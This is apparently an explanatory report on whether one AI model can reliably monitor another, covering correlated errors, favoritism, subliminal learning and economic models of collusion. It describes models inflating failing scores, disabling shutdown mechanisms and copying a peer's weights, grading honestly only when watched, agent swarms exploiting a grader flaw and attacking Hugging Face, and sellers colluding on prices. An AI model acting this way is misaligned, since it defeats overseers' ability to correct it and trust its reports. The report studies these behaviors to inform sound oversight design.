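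Training has sometimes led models to favor their own developer. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and used other models to score how favorable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favorable to their own developer, even after adjusting for how bad each story was and how kind each model was in general. On a scale where 1 would mean a model was wholly favorable about its own company and wholly unfavorable about the rest, favoritism was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper found no such favoritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

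Finke and Casper couldn't tell where the models' favoritism toward their own companies came from. A developer may have trained for it, or it may be a side effect of, for example, training on text that employees wrote. They also consider whether a model might protect its company's reputation as a way of protecting itself. At all four companies the newest model showed the least favoritism, so favoritism in one version may be gone from the next. But the newer models may just have been better at noticing a test.

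Models can also be biased against their own developer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst, and mentioned in passing that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini was slightly biased against Google. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) measured whether models that write code lean towards their own provider's services. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards Google's services by 19 percentage points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned away from them by 4.5. One Amazon model leaned towards Amazon's services by 12 points, and another leaned away by 14.

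Even a dependable tie to its developer wouldn't give the monitoring model a reason to care about the payroll. If it favored Anthropic, it might readily report faults in OpenAI's code, but it might also report faults that didn't exist and overlook real ones in anything Anthropic had built.

We can't work out a model's aims from knowing which companies its developer competes with. Researchers know more about whether models make different mistakes, because they can measure mistakes with any set of questions that has an answer key.

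### Two checkers that miss the same faults

Suppose that over a year the acting model puts 1,000 faults into the payroll code. It tests its own work before handing it over and misses 10 percent of them, so 100 remain. The monitoring model also misses 10 percent of faults in general. How many get past both depends on the correlation between their misses, r. This is 0 if one model's misses tell us nothing about the other's, and 1 if both miss exactly the same faults. When each model misses a share p, the share that both miss is

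p² + r p(1 − p).

If two checkers each miss a fraction p of cases, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same case p² of the time. The joint miss rate can exceed p² by at most p − p², or p(1 − p), and r is the fraction of this maximum excess that actually occurs.

| Correlation (r) | Faults that both models miss, out of 1,000 | How many of the acting model's 100 misses the monitoring model catches |
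|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

If an acting model and a monitoring model each miss 10 percent of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, then 5.5 percent of faults get past both, compared with 1 percent if the misses are independent. A monitoring model that catches 90 percent of faults in its vendor's tests then catches only 45 percent of the faults that reach it, because the acting model has already removed most of the faults the monitor would catch.

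Both models may have missed those 55 faults because they learned the same wrong rule for rounding overtime pay, without either intending to hide anything. An investigator who later found the faults might still suspect collusion, since both models failed to report the same faults far more often than would happen by chance. The investigator could test for this by showing the monitoring model the same faulty code under another author's name. A model that can't detect the fault will miss it again, while one that was shielding the acting model, if any models do that, might report it once the name has changed.

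### How alike the mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because people who write such questions try to make some wrong answers tempting.

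After allowing for other factors such as accuracy, the match rate for models from the same company was only about 2 percentage points higher in the smaller set and 7 points higher in the larger one. More accurate models also matched each other more often, even across companies. A Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

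These figures describe which wrong answer two models choose once both are wrong, so they aren't values of r. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a broader measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is how often two models would give the same answer, right or wrong, if each picked its answers according to the probabilities it assigns to them. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions. By chance, they would both be right on 64 percent and give the same wrong answer on 1.3 percent (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), so chance agreement is 65.3 percent. If they agree on 80 percent, their CAPA is (80 − 65.3) / (100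 − 65.3), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models were more similar in the more accurate groups, and harder questions explained little of this trend. All the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the questions were multiple-choice.

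Newer work suggests the trend has continued. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested language models as judges that pick the better of two answers. On 400 pairs of answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. (With p at 8 percent and r at 0.56, the formula above gives 7.4 times for a pair.) The average error correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models, so changing the developer made almost no difference.

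In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges by a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges with the same accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges.

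Some of this similarity may come from errors in the answer keys. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves. Errors in the key matter most for accurate models, which make few errors of their own. Suppose two judges each make independent errors on 5 percent of pairs, but the key is wrong on 3 percent. Both would appear to be wrong on 7.7 percent of pairs, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding errors to the key barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many mistakes of their own that a few more would make little difference.

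A correlation of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable guess for two leading models, though it may be a little high. None of these researchers measured missed faults in long pieces of code, where the correlation could be quite different.

### A weaker checker may catch more

Hossain and colleagues also compared the leading models with five small open-weight ones, which were right only 66 percent of the time. The errors of a leading model and a small one had an average correlation of just 0.07. For checkers with different miss rates p₁ and p₂, the joint miss rate is p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). Suppose the acting model again misses 10 percent of its faults:

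| Monitoring model | Its own miss rate | Correlation with the acting model | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model from another developer | 10% | 0.56 | 60 |
| Small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 44 |

The small model catches more of the faults that matter, although it is a much worse checker overall. But if it also objected to a third of the sound code, the staff would soon stop reading its reports. It would make more sense as an extra check on work where a false alarm does little harm. Combining votes didn't help in the same way. A majority vote of the three leading models was right on 93.3 percent of pairs, compared with 91.5 percent for a larger panel that included the small models.

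A company could instead look for capable models whose mistakes differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how different 38 models were by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. Compression software saves space by storing a repeated pattern only once. If two models' answers compressed together take up little more space than one model's answers compressed alone, the models have patterns in common. Tieman and Markou adjusted for how often each character appeared, so that the measure mostly reflected the order of the text.

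They then tested the models on ten unrelated sets of questions. The pairs that differed most on this measure had 48 percent fewer shared failures beyond chance than the pairs that differed least. Pairs whose answers differed most in meaning showed almost no such reduction. After controlling for meaning and the models' capability, the link with compression was modest (a correlation of −0.22) but ran in the same direction on all ten sets. Such a test could help a company choose between two candidates, though the company would still need to try them on faults like its own.

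### Judges that approve of work like their own

When a model judges another that makes similar mistakes, the result can look like favoritism. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Models more similar to the judge got higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B passed 71 percent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 percent right against the smaller Qwen's 41. Accuracy explained some of the general pattern, but after Goel and colleagues controlled for it, the correlation with similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge.

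A model judging answers without a key has to rely on what it has learned, so it will pass a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

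Models also tend to prefer their own output, according to earlier research that Goel and colleagues cite. This self-preference can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and in nine of the 12 pairings among Qwen-based models, the judge favoured its relative. But a judge may prefer its own family's work because that work is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that separates bias from real differences in quality by using tasks whose answers people can verify.

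Betley and colleagues removed that difficulty by using four answers from the same model for each question. They labeled the answers at random with the names of four different models and gave coding agents a file of the questions and answers. An unbiased agent would have chosen each name 25 percent of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent chose answers labeled as an older Claude model's 37 percent of the time and those labeled as OpenAI's GPT-4o's 26 percent. OpenAI's agent favored the GPT-4o label on everyday questions but not on proofs. The agents never mentioned the names as a reason in the text they wrote for the user.

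The bias disappeared in both agents when they were instructed to load only the questions and answers. A company can therefore reduce this kind of favoritism by removing the acting model's name from its work. Finke and Casper's results fit with this, since the models that scored answers in their experiment didn't know which company's model had written them and showed no favoritism. Removing names doesn't address mistakes that two models share.

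### Why the models are alike

Developers train their models on much of the same public text and use similar methods, so we would expect some similarity, but nobody has worked out how much each cause contributes. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and they suspect that a different internal design would add little diversity. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible cause by giving three small models further training that rewarded good judgments. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so that kind of training can't explain the similarity by itself.

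When the same small model was trained twice with only the random settings changed, the two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Repeating part of the training therefore produced a second judge that added little to the first.

A more direct cause is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Goel and colleagues studied a related method in which a strong student learned from a weaker teacher's answers. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, passing their teachers' 79.2. Students improved more on tasks where they had been less like their teachers, because the teachers then had knowledge that the students lacked. Presumably, the more a student learns this way, the less it differs from its teacher.

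In September 2026, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and listed the models each had allegedly used. According to the agencies, Moonshot AI took a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. The advisory lists Claude models for all six developers, so two Chinese models may share a teacher even if neither developer copied the other.

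The agencies didn't measure whether distillation had made the models' errors more alike, and a student model may learn to write code from its teacher without picking up all its blind spots. But if the agencies' account is right, a company that used Kimi K3 to monitor Claude Fable 5 would be using a monitor that had learned partly from the model it was checking, even though their developers are on different continents.

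### What a model can learn from another's numbers

Distillation can pass on preferences as well as skills and mistakes. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment first done by Cloud and colleagues. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the numbers and use them to fine-tune a student model, which means training an existing model further on a narrow set of data. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes says cats, although it has never seen the teacher mention them. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

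In the original work, the preference passed between models built on the same base model but not between models built on different ones, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A base model is what the long first stage of training produces, before a developer adapts it. Cloud and colleagues' explanation was that if two models start with the same internal numbers, training one to imitate the other's outputs, even on an unrelated task, tends to move its numbers toward the other's.

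*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, an open model, in either direction. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models and found some transfer between different models. They counted a trial as a success if the student preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student did, none of which had learned from a biased teacher.

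| Teacher and student | Successful trials | Typical rise in preference in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Pythia models with the same starting numbers but training data in a different order | 47% | 6 points |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is much stronger with one. It is weak enough between different models that a smaller experiment could easily miss it.

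Researchers also disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a popular shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and that it often vanished when they changed the model's standing instructions. Tang and colleagues produced it without LoRA. In either case, reading the training data isn't a reliable way to avoid it, because the data contains nothing suspicious.

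The effect extends beyond favorite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) got a teacher model to cheat at computer chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. A student built on the same base model and trained only on the teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, up from 11 percent before the training. In another experiment, a teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Its student, also trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5 percent of such questions and never for questions with a man's name. A tendency can thus pass between models along with its trigger, which would make it hard to notice in ordinary tests.

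Suppose the company with the payroll software fine-tunes its monitoring model on thousands of examples of the acting model's work to teach it what normal code looks like. If both models have the same base, the monitoring model could pick up a tendency to cut corners even if every example is faultless. This can also happen when the models come from different developers, because both developers may have adapted the same open-weight model. A monitoring model with a different base is much less likely to pick up the tendency.

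Two models from different developers may end up with the same aim even if neither has seen the other's output. If both developers reward their models for code that passes automatic tests, for example, each model may learn to satisfy the tests without doing the work.

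## Do AI models report each other or cover for each other?

A monitoring model that spots a fault in the payroll code still has to report it. In 2026 researchers tested what models do when an honest report would harm another model. That year groups of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) at Google DeepMind and OpenAI also had the chance to report one another outside any planned test.

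### Marking a colleague that faces shutdown

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight leading models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if done properly. In one task, a model had to score 20 of the other model's answers, knowing that the company would retire any model below a certain score. The answers were bad enough to fail. In another, it had to move files off a server that was about to close, and was told to take only those updated since the start of 2025. One of the older files held the other model's weights, the internal numbers it needs to run.

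The model also received a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, which showed how well it had worked with its partner in the past. Nobody asked the models to protect their partners, but all eight sometimes did. They raised a partner's failing scores, switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied the partner's weights to another server. They did this more for trusted partners, but they also protected some partners with a bad record.

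The highest rates appear in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn 2026), which reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7 percent of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied its partner's weights in up to 97 percent. Sometimes a model graded another model accurately when it believed people were watching and leniently when it didn't.

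Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly. It called the shutdown unethical and argued that its partner deserved an appeal. Staff can handle a refusal much more easily than an inflated score, because after a refusal they know they don't have an assessment and can get one elsewhere.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the experiment with five of the models and mostly found the same pattern, with models protecting better partners more. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same set-up, possibly because Google had altered the model. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

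The replication also replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the human got about as much protection as the AI. This counts against the idea that the models were loyal to other AI systems in particular. They seemed reluctant to give a low score when it would have serious consequences for the recipient, whether human or AI.

*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, by Yang, describes a separate experiment with four models. Some overrode the shutdown decision, some refused on moral grounds, and some complied fully. The largest numbers, though, are for models protecting themselves. GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown in 1 percent of trials when it knew of no other model and in 43 percent when it knew of one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2 to 83 percent. These figures suggest that knowing about another model changes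 how a model behaves, but they don't measure how often a monitoring model would cover for another.

All these experiments put the model in an invented situation where an honest answer had a drastic result. If a monitoring model reports a fault in payroll software, someone usually just fixes the code. The model may then have much less reason to withhold a report, but we can't tell from the shutdown experiments how much less.

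### Would another developer's model be stricter?

A company choosing a monitoring model would want to know whether models protect other models from the same developer more than they protect a rival's. Potter and colleagues tested three kinds of partner with different records of cooperation, and the replication added human partners, but neither comparison shows whether the partner's developer makes a difference. The closest evidence comes from models grading work when no model faces shutdown.

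Some AI models seem to slightly favor their own family when they judge other models' work. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT models gave higher scores to work from their own families, even after controlling for quality, while Llama and Mistral models did not. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found similar small biases when Gemini and Claude models labeled personality traits in other models' answers, but only for some traits.

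In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored about 450 transcripts on a five-point scale. The Claude judge rated Claude models 0.34 points above the others, but this doesn't suggest favoritism, because the GPT judge put them 0.39 points ahead and the Gemini judge 0.35. After adjusting for how each judge used the scale, the remaining bias was 0.01 points.

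A model can be much more lenient towards its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models rated the same action when a user presented it in a new conversation and when it appeared as something the model had just done. Models tended to rate the action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, models wrote unsafe code after following malicious instructions planted in the files, and they were five times as likely to approve that code when it appeared as their own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own previous step.

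Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and the bias was much weaker or absent when another model or a human had produced the action. So a copy of the acting model that reviews the code in a new conversation should avoid most of this leniency, though it would still tend to miss the same faults. Khullar and colleagues think the bias probably has different causes from collusion, but the result is similar for anyone relying on the report.

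### A hundred copies of one model

Google DeepMind found many whistleblowers in a large group of copies of one model, where we would expect few if copies were inclined to protect each other. tbreak traces the case to *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which Davide Paglieri and five colleagues published in September 2026.

Researchers set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures, written in a language that lets a computer check proofs. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same weights and core instructions but different mathematical specialties. They could post on a message board, write to each other privately and read a library of every proof the grading program had accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organizers would detect it.

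After about an hour, the agents had solved 37 of the problems. Then one found a flaw in the grading program that let it pass off a fake proof as a real one. The library automatically stored the fakes, other agents copied the trick, and within 27 minutes they had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
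| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and raised the alarm |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Only 38 of the 100 agents noticed the cheating, and 24 of them, or 63 percent, raised the alarm. In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes one agent that filed bug reports and stopped work until the organizers restored order, and another that announced on the public board, "This conference is a sham!" Some agents that had started cheating themselves also reported the flaw they were using.

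Two copies of a model may cooperate because each expects the other to reason as it does, but the 100 DeepMind agents, all copies of one model, didn't all make the same choice. They had different specialties and learned of the cheating at different times, which may have been enough to make them choose differently. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the split appeared again in independent runs. So testing one copy once would be a poor way to predict what a hundred will do.

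That doesn't make it safe to rely on copies to monitor each other. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that bad behavior which develops during a task may be correlated across copies, and in this case one agent's discovery did spread to others. Most of the group also had access to the evidence but failed to raise the alarm simply because they were busy with other work, like the Israeli junior ministers who concentrated on their own policy areas.

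Like coalition partners, the whistleblowers lost out when others cheated. Each problem closed permanently once an agent had submitted an accepted proof, so every accepted fake left less for honest agents to solve. But the same rule also helped push the converts towards cheating. They saw cheats take problems they were still working on, and one concluded that the threatened penalty "now appears to be a bluff".

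They had good reason to think so, because the whistleblowers sent their complaints to a channel that nobody read during the run, and they couldn't remove a fake proof or penalize the agent that had submitted it. In the extended version of Martin and Vanberg's game, h was above zero because they bore part of the harm, and q was zero because their challenges had no chance of succeeding. But this case was unplanned, and the researchers didn't compare it with a run in which cheating didn't harm the honest agents, so it can't show that they spoke up because of the loss.

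### Twelve hundred agents and no report

Agents at OpenAI behaved very differently in July 2026. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the company set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 found one another on a hidden message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for ways to beat the test.

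Many of the agents recognized that this was outside their assignment. OpenAI and an outside team from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI and none that alerted it. Agents occasionally restrained each other. When one proposed using the stolen access to email a real person, another objected and the first dropped the idea. But they settled such matters among themselves, so their objections didn't help OpenAI.

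Coalition research suggests that a party that shares in the proceeds has less reason to expose its partner, which may help explain the difference between the two groups. OpenAI's agents benefited from one another's discoveries, and some gave up their own chances to help the group, while DeepMind's honest agents lost problems to the cheats. But the two groups also used different companies' models, and DeepMind's agents had an open library and an official place to complain. The outside team examined only a narrow slice of the episode and relied heavily on AI models to interpret the data, and those models sometimes missed evidence.

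Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026) reports 17 controlled experiments on how cheating spreads, by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, using six models. The agents worked on programming exercises in which one automatic test was faulty. They were told not to get around the test, but they could report it.

In one experiment with teams, 94 percent of agents that saw a colleague's accepted shortcut broke the rule themselves, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only legitimate work. Models differed a lot, however. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut. In networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11 to 30 percent over several rounds, but warnings from rule-following agents limited its spread.

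Vaid planted the first violation in most of these experiments, so they show more about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts. They also suggest that a monitoring model can do harm by approving bad work, because other agents may take the approval as permission. Rejecting bad work doesn't reliably stop agents from cheating. In an experiment where an AI reviewer turned down almost every improper solution, 59 of 172 agents, or 34 percent, still broke the rule.

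### Sellers that keep prices up

Researchers have studied collusion between AI models in markets for longer than in any other setting. In a typical experiment, two models run competing firms that sell similar products. Over hundreds of rounds, each model sets a price, sees what the other charged, and tries to earn as much as it can. Researchers compare their prices with the competitive price, at which neither firm would gain by changing its own price alone.

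Fish and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that models given ordinary business instructions soon charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude, partly because they avoided starting price wars. Small changes in the wording of the instructions could make the effect much stronger or weaker.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether such collusion survives when the sellers differ. Most of their sellers ran on versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China. Patient sellers had instructions to maximize long-term profit, while impatient ones considered only short-term profit.

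| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two patient sellers, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient sellers, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Differences in the sellers' aims and in the information they could see weakened the collusion, but a difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model tended to set the high price and the smaller one followed. This is consistent with the doubt about buying a watcher just because it is a different product.

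Oversight doesn't work equally well on every model. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Anto and Vazquez had three models set prices under three kinds of supervision. The supervisor only kept a record, asked for one revision, or vetoed the price.

A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level. DeepSeek-Chat V3 responded more to a request for revision, which brought its prices below that level. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under every kind of supervision. It treated the price limit as a hard constraint in its notes and set prices just under that limit, much as a minister in Martin and Vanberg's game proposes the lowest policy a partner will accept. The study tested only three models in one simple market, so it can't establish which kind of supervision is best in general, but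 it shows that results from one model may not apply to another.

Anto and Vazquez also compared the models' private notes, their public explanations and a form on which they could declare what they were doing. The form was the most informative, but none of the three reliably revealed a model's strategy. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing the reasons each of nine models wrote down with the factors that statistically predicted its prices. In markets with three sellers, GPT-5's written reasoning accurately reflected which rivals it was responding to, but its prices were still above the competitive level. The most collusive model wrote openly about cooperating but gave a misleading account of what drove its prices.

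But high prices don't prove that the sellers are colluding. A cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who undercuts the rest, and Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, looked for that punishment directly. They copied a running market and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, for example from 1.81 to 1.63. If the rival then cut its own price by more than an ordinary competitor would, and the first seller lost by cutting, the rival was enforcing high prices.

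Tran and Yu tested nine models without extra training, and only one punished a price cut. Some others followed rules of thumb that changed with the unit of currency, so their prices could look collusive in one currency and competitive in another. Most models that wrote about price wars never started one. Tran and Yu also trained small models against different rivals. Two kinds of training led to the same cartel-like profits, but only one produced sellers that punished price cuts, and not in every training run.

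### Why silence is easier to keep up than high prices

An AI monitor that stays silent about another AI is in a different position from a colluding seller, so the ease with which price collusion breaks down is little reassurance. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a month at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 for a month, and then a price war leaves both with 6 a month. Undercutting gains the seller 5 but loses it 4 in each month of the war, so the threat of a two-month war is enough to deter it. Without that threat, each seller would undercut the other and the high price would collapse.

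A monitoring model can stay silent about a fault even without a threat if the fault doesn't affect it and it has no incentive to report. Mixing different models can break up a cartel by making it harder for sellers to coordinate, but it wouldn't prevent this silence in the same way, because the two models don't need to coordinate.

A model's silence is also harder to notice than a cartel's high prices, which customers can see even if they can't tell what caused them, because people reading a report can't see what it leaves out. A cartel usually needs most sellers to take part, while a company that relies on one monitoring model may get no warning if that model doesn't report a problem.

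Still, the pricing research shows that models can reach a harmful outcome together without an agreement, sometimes while mostly ignoring each other. A monitoring model might similarly stay silent out of habit. To test this, researchers have to change the model's situation and see whether it starts to report.

### What might be behind the silence

Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that the team did not know why the models protected one another. Several explanations are possible, and each leads to different predictions. The models may have been acting out a familiar story about robots and their makers, overgeneralizing a lesson about avoiding harm, responding to hints in the documents, or showing a lasting tendency to preserve other models. In ordinary code review, a watcher could also have missed the fault.

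| Possible cause | What we would expect to see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training to be helpful and avoid harm | The model protects people too, and reports freely when nobody would suffer | Human employees got about as much protection as AI partners |
| Role-play | Protection fades in routine work with no dramatic story | Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied weights in commercial coding tools, though the story was the same |
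| Cues in the prompt | Protection falls when researchers remove the cue | Trusted partners got more protection, but partners with bad records got some |
| Shared error | The model misses the fault even when nothing depends on the report | This can't explain a disabled shutdown mechanism |
| A stable aim | Protection persists across wordings, settings and amounts of reasoning | Rates changed with the amount of reasoning, in opposite directions for different models |

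Researchers disagree most about how far cues in the prompt explain such behavior. Kahn reports that a Google DeepMind team traced earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown largely to prompts that stressed how important the goal was, and that the behavior almost disappeared without that language. *SchemeArena* (2026) likewise found that adding a long-term goal sharply increased scheming in all five agents it tested, although some schemed without one. Song replies that the peer-preservation prompts contained no such language. But they did contain a record of past cooperation, which may be a different kind of cue.

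Shared error is the easiest explanation to rule out in the shutdown experiments. In the replication, a model classified the reasoning of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and found that 99 percent of the transcripts with misbehavior contained both an acknowledgment of a conflict with the instructions and a justification for going ahead. Written reasoning isn't always accurate, as Lee and Park found, but a model that hadn't noticed the conflict would have had no reason to justify going ahead.

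The evidence that models have a stable aim of protecting each other is mixed. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally protected their partners more than larger ones, which suggests weak safety training as much as a considered plan. But in the replication, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, misbehaved at about the same total rate at three stages of training (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1). By the end it copied weights less often but faked good behavior more. Training may have changed the form the tendency took without removing it, but one model is weak evidence for that.

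A company could borrow Tran and Yu's approach to find out why its own monitoring model stays silent. Suppose the staff plant 100 known faults in the payroll code and have the model review the same code several times, each time in a new conversation with one detail changed. The results might look like this:

| What the monitoring model learns beforehand | Faults it reports |
|---|---|
| Nothing will happen to the author | 90 |
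| A bad report will lead to the shutdown of the author, a trusted AI partner | 60 |
| A bad report will cost the author, a trusted human colleague, their job | 60 |
| A bad report will lead to the shutdown of the author, an AI it has never worked with | 85 |

In this invented example, the model misses 10 faults even when nothing is at stake, because it lacks the skill to find them. It leaves out another 30 when a report would end a trusted partner's work. Loyalty to AI systems isn't the reason, since the model protects a human colleague just as much. Most of the effect disappears without the history of cooperation, so that history is probably the main cue. A similar comparison would show whether it matters who developed the AI being reviewed, and it is still needed despite the published peer-preservation results.

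The staff would have to repeat the test in very different settings and with newer versions of the model to look for a stable aim. They would also have to vary whether the model has reason to think anyone is checking, since some models in Potter and colleagues' experiments marked honestly only when they thought someone was. A model that recognized the exercise as a test could still report all 90 faults every time. That is one reason to look for evidence inside the models as well as in their reports. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* describes an early technique for doing so.

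## What makes silence pay, and how can a designer change that?

A watcher who finds something wrong can report it or take something in return for keeping quiet. Economists began to model this choice in the 1980s, with foremen, auditors and inspectors in mind. They wanted to know how the people in charge could make reporting the better option for the watcher without being able to see deals between the watcher and the watched.

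### A supervisor who takes bribes

Tirole (1985) was the first to analyze bribery in a chain of principal, supervisor and agent, in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that became a journal article a year later. One of the paper's examples is a factory where a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived. A production engineer tests a sample and tells the owner how many failed, but can understate the number.

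If the owner could see every payment between the worker and the engineer, the owner could solve the problem by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves no reason to lie, and docking the worker's pay for each fault the engineer reports. But suppose the worker can secretly pay the engineer, and each reported fault costs the worker 10. The worker will then pay up to 10 to keep a fault out of the report, and an engineer on a fixed wage gains by accepting even 1. Tirole shows that hidden payments can make the engineer useless to the owner in this example, because the worker and engineer choose whichever report brings them the most money in total and then share it.

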